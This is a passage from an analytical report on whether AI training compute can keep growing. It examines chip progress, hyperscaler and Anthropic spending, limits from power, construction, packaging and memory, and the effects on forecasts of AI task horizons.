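In every row, ten years of slower chip progress leave computing power lower by a factor of 5.4. The lag differs between rows because computing power grows by that factor in a year when spending is rising fast, but grows only through chip progress when spending is constant. To avoid any shortfall, buyers would have to increase their spending by an additional 18% each year, and after ten years they would be paying 5.4 times as much as they otherwise would.

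Nobody can sustain the 3.5-fold annual growth in the first row for ten years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost $1 trillion after five and a half years. A slowdown in chip improvement during a spending boom therefore does little harm at first, but its effect grows as the boom fades.

### Training runs are outgrowing the supply of chips

The second row of the table describes the whole market. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by the growth in price-performance gives 1.68-fold annual growth in spending. There are some signs that sales have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Rubin sales had not yet appeared in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending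 in July 2026.

If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and the supply grows only 2.5-fold, the amount those runs use doubles each year relative to supply. Part of the difference comes from longer training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. The rest has to come from giving the largest runs a bigger share of the world's chips, or from using the chips more efficiently, for example by calculating with numbers stored in fewer bits.

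Growth in training computation could slow more if training runs stop getting longer than if chips improve more slowly. In this analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows 4.8-fold a year, doubling every 5.3 months. Training runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, and without that increase the doubling time would be 6.7 months. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, which is more than the 1.4-fold figure implies. Removing a third of the doublings would raise the doubling time to 8 months.

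Developers can postpone a slowdown in training growth by moving chips from other uses to training. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that this could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years. After that, training can grow only about as fast as developers' total computing power, unless their software improves.

### Who is paying

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so funding depends mainly on a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of all but Oracle. These four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year. Because price-performance is also growing, 84% more money buys 2.7 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that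 computing capacity actually grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, since all four companies have indicated that spending will rise. That would still be a slowdown, with growth of only 35 to 39%. The computing power bought per year would double if price-performance kept growing as before, or grow 1.7-fold if price-performance doubled every three years.

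Until recently, the companies paid for this from their own profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than in the year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital expenditure at these three companies, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in that quarter. Further growth therefore requires higher profits, borrowing or new investors.

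AI developers have also signed very large contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. An amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

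Such a commitment is weaker evidence than money spent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or can be cancelled, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside the total.

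The schedule also implies much slower growth than in recent years. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the remaining $381 billion averages about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. This implies growth of roughly 27% a year from the first year's $70.7 billion, close to the third row of the table above. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then, so the schedule is a lower bound on its plans.

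Whether Anthropic can pay depends on its revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. The payments due in the next twelve months are slightly larger than that yearly figure. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term agreements. A shortage of chips can thus reduce the computing power a dollar buys even while chips improve.

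Some evidence suggests that demand is weakening. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that, in payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses, AI spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. He links this to the falling share prices of companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to rent out AI chips and now face rising interest rates. An index of chip makers' shares also lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

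These signs do not yet show that investment is falling. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, though Blodget's monthly estimates suggest that the rate was much lower by September. Customers' spending can also stall because AI gets cheaper. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The share prices matter more for companies that depend on borrowing than for Amazon or Google, which have large businesses outside AI.

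### What additional processors require

Even buyers with enough money need electricity, buildings, packaging and memory for their chips. The next table shows estimates of how fast each must grow to keep the supply of computing power rising 2.5-fold a year. The first column of figures uses current trends in price-performance and in Nvidia's GPUs, whose 16-bit speed grows 62% a year and whose speed per watt doubles every 1.57 years. The second assumes that price-performance, speed per chip and speed per watt all slow to doubling every three years.

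| Requirement | Yearly growth at current chip progress | Yearly growth after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Packaged chips | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Electricity | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Memory | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold |

The memory row assumes that each chip's memory keeps doubling every 3.3 years, the recent rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. If slower chips came with less memory, the increase would be smaller.

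#### Electricity

AI chips and the equipment around them draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to an Epoch AI guide of July 2026. If the figure was 30 gigawatts in mid-2026, growing 1.6-fold a year would raise it to about 200 in four years. Bain's *Technology Report* gives the same figure for 2030, with half of it in the United States, where electricity demand has been fairly flat for twenty years. If speed per watt doubled every three years, the same amount of computing would need about 465 gigawatts.

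Better manufacturing alone will probably not prevent such a slowdown. If TSMC repeated the 25 to 30% power saving of its newest process every two years, efficiency would double every four to five years, and chip designers would have to supply the remaining gains.

The price of electricity is a minor problem compared with its availability. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion to build and equip. Running it at full power for a year takes 9.6 million megawatt-hours, which would cost a little under $1 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour. Its owners could pay twice the usual price for electricity without much effect on the total cost of computing. But the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and paying more for electricity doesn't speed up construction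 much.

At the same cost per gigawatt, expanding from 30 to 200 gigawatts by 2030 would cost about $5.4 trillion, or $1.35 trillion a year. The yearly figure is more than Fitzgerald expects four of the largest buyers to invest in 2027, though other companies and governments also build data centres. A lack of money could therefore stop this expansion as easily as a lack of power.

#### Construction

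Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Upgrading an existing chip factory also takes about two years, because the manufacturing equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new factory takes four to five years.

These delays would limit how quickly the industry could respond to an unexpected slowdown in chips. If computing power per dollar began doubling only every three years, it would be a factor of 1.4 below the current trend after two years and a factor of about 2.1 below it by the time a new factory opened. Builders could make up the two-year shortfall with a moderate number of extra chips if they recognised the slowdown early.

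Some projects have gone much faster than usual. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while comparable projects typically took one to two years. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to be ready in late 2029 or 2030. In November 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have a capacity equal to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

The largest single sites have grown faster than the market as a whole. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips at a Google site to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis. If Hyperion is the next site to set the record, the doubling time will rise to about 11 months. Microsoft has already cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity.

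#### Packaging

AI chips need advanced packaging, which places processors and stacks of memory side by side on a common base with dense wiring. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI chips on a lack of packaging capacity, which he expected to last about a year and a half. Manufacturers still sold six times as much computing power that year as the year before. Packaging lines are easier to add than whole chip factories, so a packaging shortage is more likely to delay growth than to stop it. But adding chips instead of improving them requires more packaging capacity, because every additional chip needs its own place in a package.

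#### Memory

Memory is the clearest shortage at the end of 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and orders for AI already take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash memory. IDC expects supply to stay tight through 2027 and ease only in the second half of 2028. It expects new capacity to go to AI and other servers first.

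So far AI companies have obtained more memory partly by outbidding makers of other products. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and shipments of phones sold for less than $200 to fall from 533 million to 180 million. AI companies can divert this memory only once. If AI takes half of the memory supply and its needs grow 1.9-fold a year, it would need nearly all of today's capacity within a year. After that, AI memory could grow only as fast as total memory production.

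Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that the company expects it to get worse in 2027 and persist through 2028. Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, so it has a commercial interest in making customers worry about supply. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports that the consultancy expects the shortage to ease considerably in 2027 as manufacturers expand DRAM production, and sees a possible downturn in 2029. IDC's forecast is the most recent, and IDC, unlike Samsung, does not sell memory, but memory markets have often moved quickly from shortage to surplus.

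A memory shortage reduces the value of some chips more than others. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which act over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Recent chips have evidently improved faster at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, so a forecast based only on FLOP/s can miss progress as well as shortages.

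### When growth has to slow

Most published projections put the end of the current growth around 2030, but for different reasons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing, investment, hardware and energy can all continue until then, though this does not mean that investors will choose to pay. It names changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

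Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, allows a rough estimate of when chip supply would limit training runs. It estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach the low end of that range in late 2028, the central estimate in early 2030 and the high end in 2031. The projection put the supply of chips in 2030 at the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s, a twentyfold range.

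Money also limits the number of processors, because spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. There is no exact share of the economy at which investors must stop. If the four companies' investment kept growing 84% a year from about $730 billion in 2026, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, roughly 8% of the world's current annual economic output. At the 37% growth that Fitzgerald's figure for 2027 implies, it would reach $10 trillion around 2034. Spending by other buyers would add to these amounts.

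Investors may stop well before that. Epoch AI mentions an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but calls this result dubious. The model largely ignores how long construction takes. Investors reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

Epoch AI expects a five-year delay before OpenAI owns a trillion dollars' worth of hardware, but the delay could be shorter. Developers can apply for permits before they have all the money, governments could pay for projects in advance, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Better measurements of AI models' economic value would let investors decide without waiting for each product to reach customers. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown but acknowledges that each tenfold increase in scale might add as little as four months to a project.

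Once spending grows only a little faster than the economy, chip progress will determine most of the growth in computing power. If spending grew 10% a year after 2030, computing power would double every 1.4 years at the current pace of price-performance improvement, and every 2.1 years if price-performance took three years to double. Reaching a thousand times the 2030 level would take 14 years in the first case and 21 in the second. The rate of chip progress therefore matters far more in forecasts for the 2040s than it has during the boom.

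### How slower growth would affect AI abilities

Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to translate these growth rates into AI abilities. They find that, with the same algorithms, a model's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) rises with the 0.454th power of its training computation, so ten times as much computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Horizons have grown faster than more computation alone would explain. They attribute the difference to better algorithms, which they estimate were worth a 3.5-fold increase in computation each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

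The forecast of a four-year delay before models can do month-long tasks accounts only for slower growth in spending. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so slower improvement in chips would lengthen the delay. The delay is longer for harder tasks and higher reliability because models reach these targets later, after more years of slow growth.

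METR (2026) cautions that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. AI would become useful for these tasks later than the forecast dates for 50% or 80% reliability, and a slowdown would probably delay this more.

The main objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assume algorithmic progress depends on computing power, when it may not. In the years they studied, computing power and research staff both grew at steady rates (OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year), so the data cannot show which of the two caused the progress.

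The next table shows how much depends on this assumption. It starts from a seven-month doubling of time horizons, assumed to result from current trends in spending and price-performance, and then assumes that price-performance slows to doubling every three years. In the last column, algorithms keep improving at their current pace, estimated at 3.5-fold a year, which means they account for 48% of past growth.

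| Yearly growth in spending | Horizon doubling time if algorithms depend on computing | Horizon doubling time if algorithms are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 7.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 1.68-fold | 15.4 months | 9.8 months |
| 1.2-fold | 28 months | 11.4 months |
| none | 50 months | 12.6 months |

The choice between the two assumptions hardly matters while spending grows quickly, but once spending stops growing, time horizons take four times as long to double under one as under the other.

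The truth may be somewhere between these columns. Researchers can find some improvements with small experiments or none, and companies expect large gains from software. Meta predicts, in a statement that Fitzgerald quotes, that its Muse models will become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But testing whether an algorithm works for a very large model can require training a fairly large one. If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, even the last column is too pessimistic, although these systems would also need chips.
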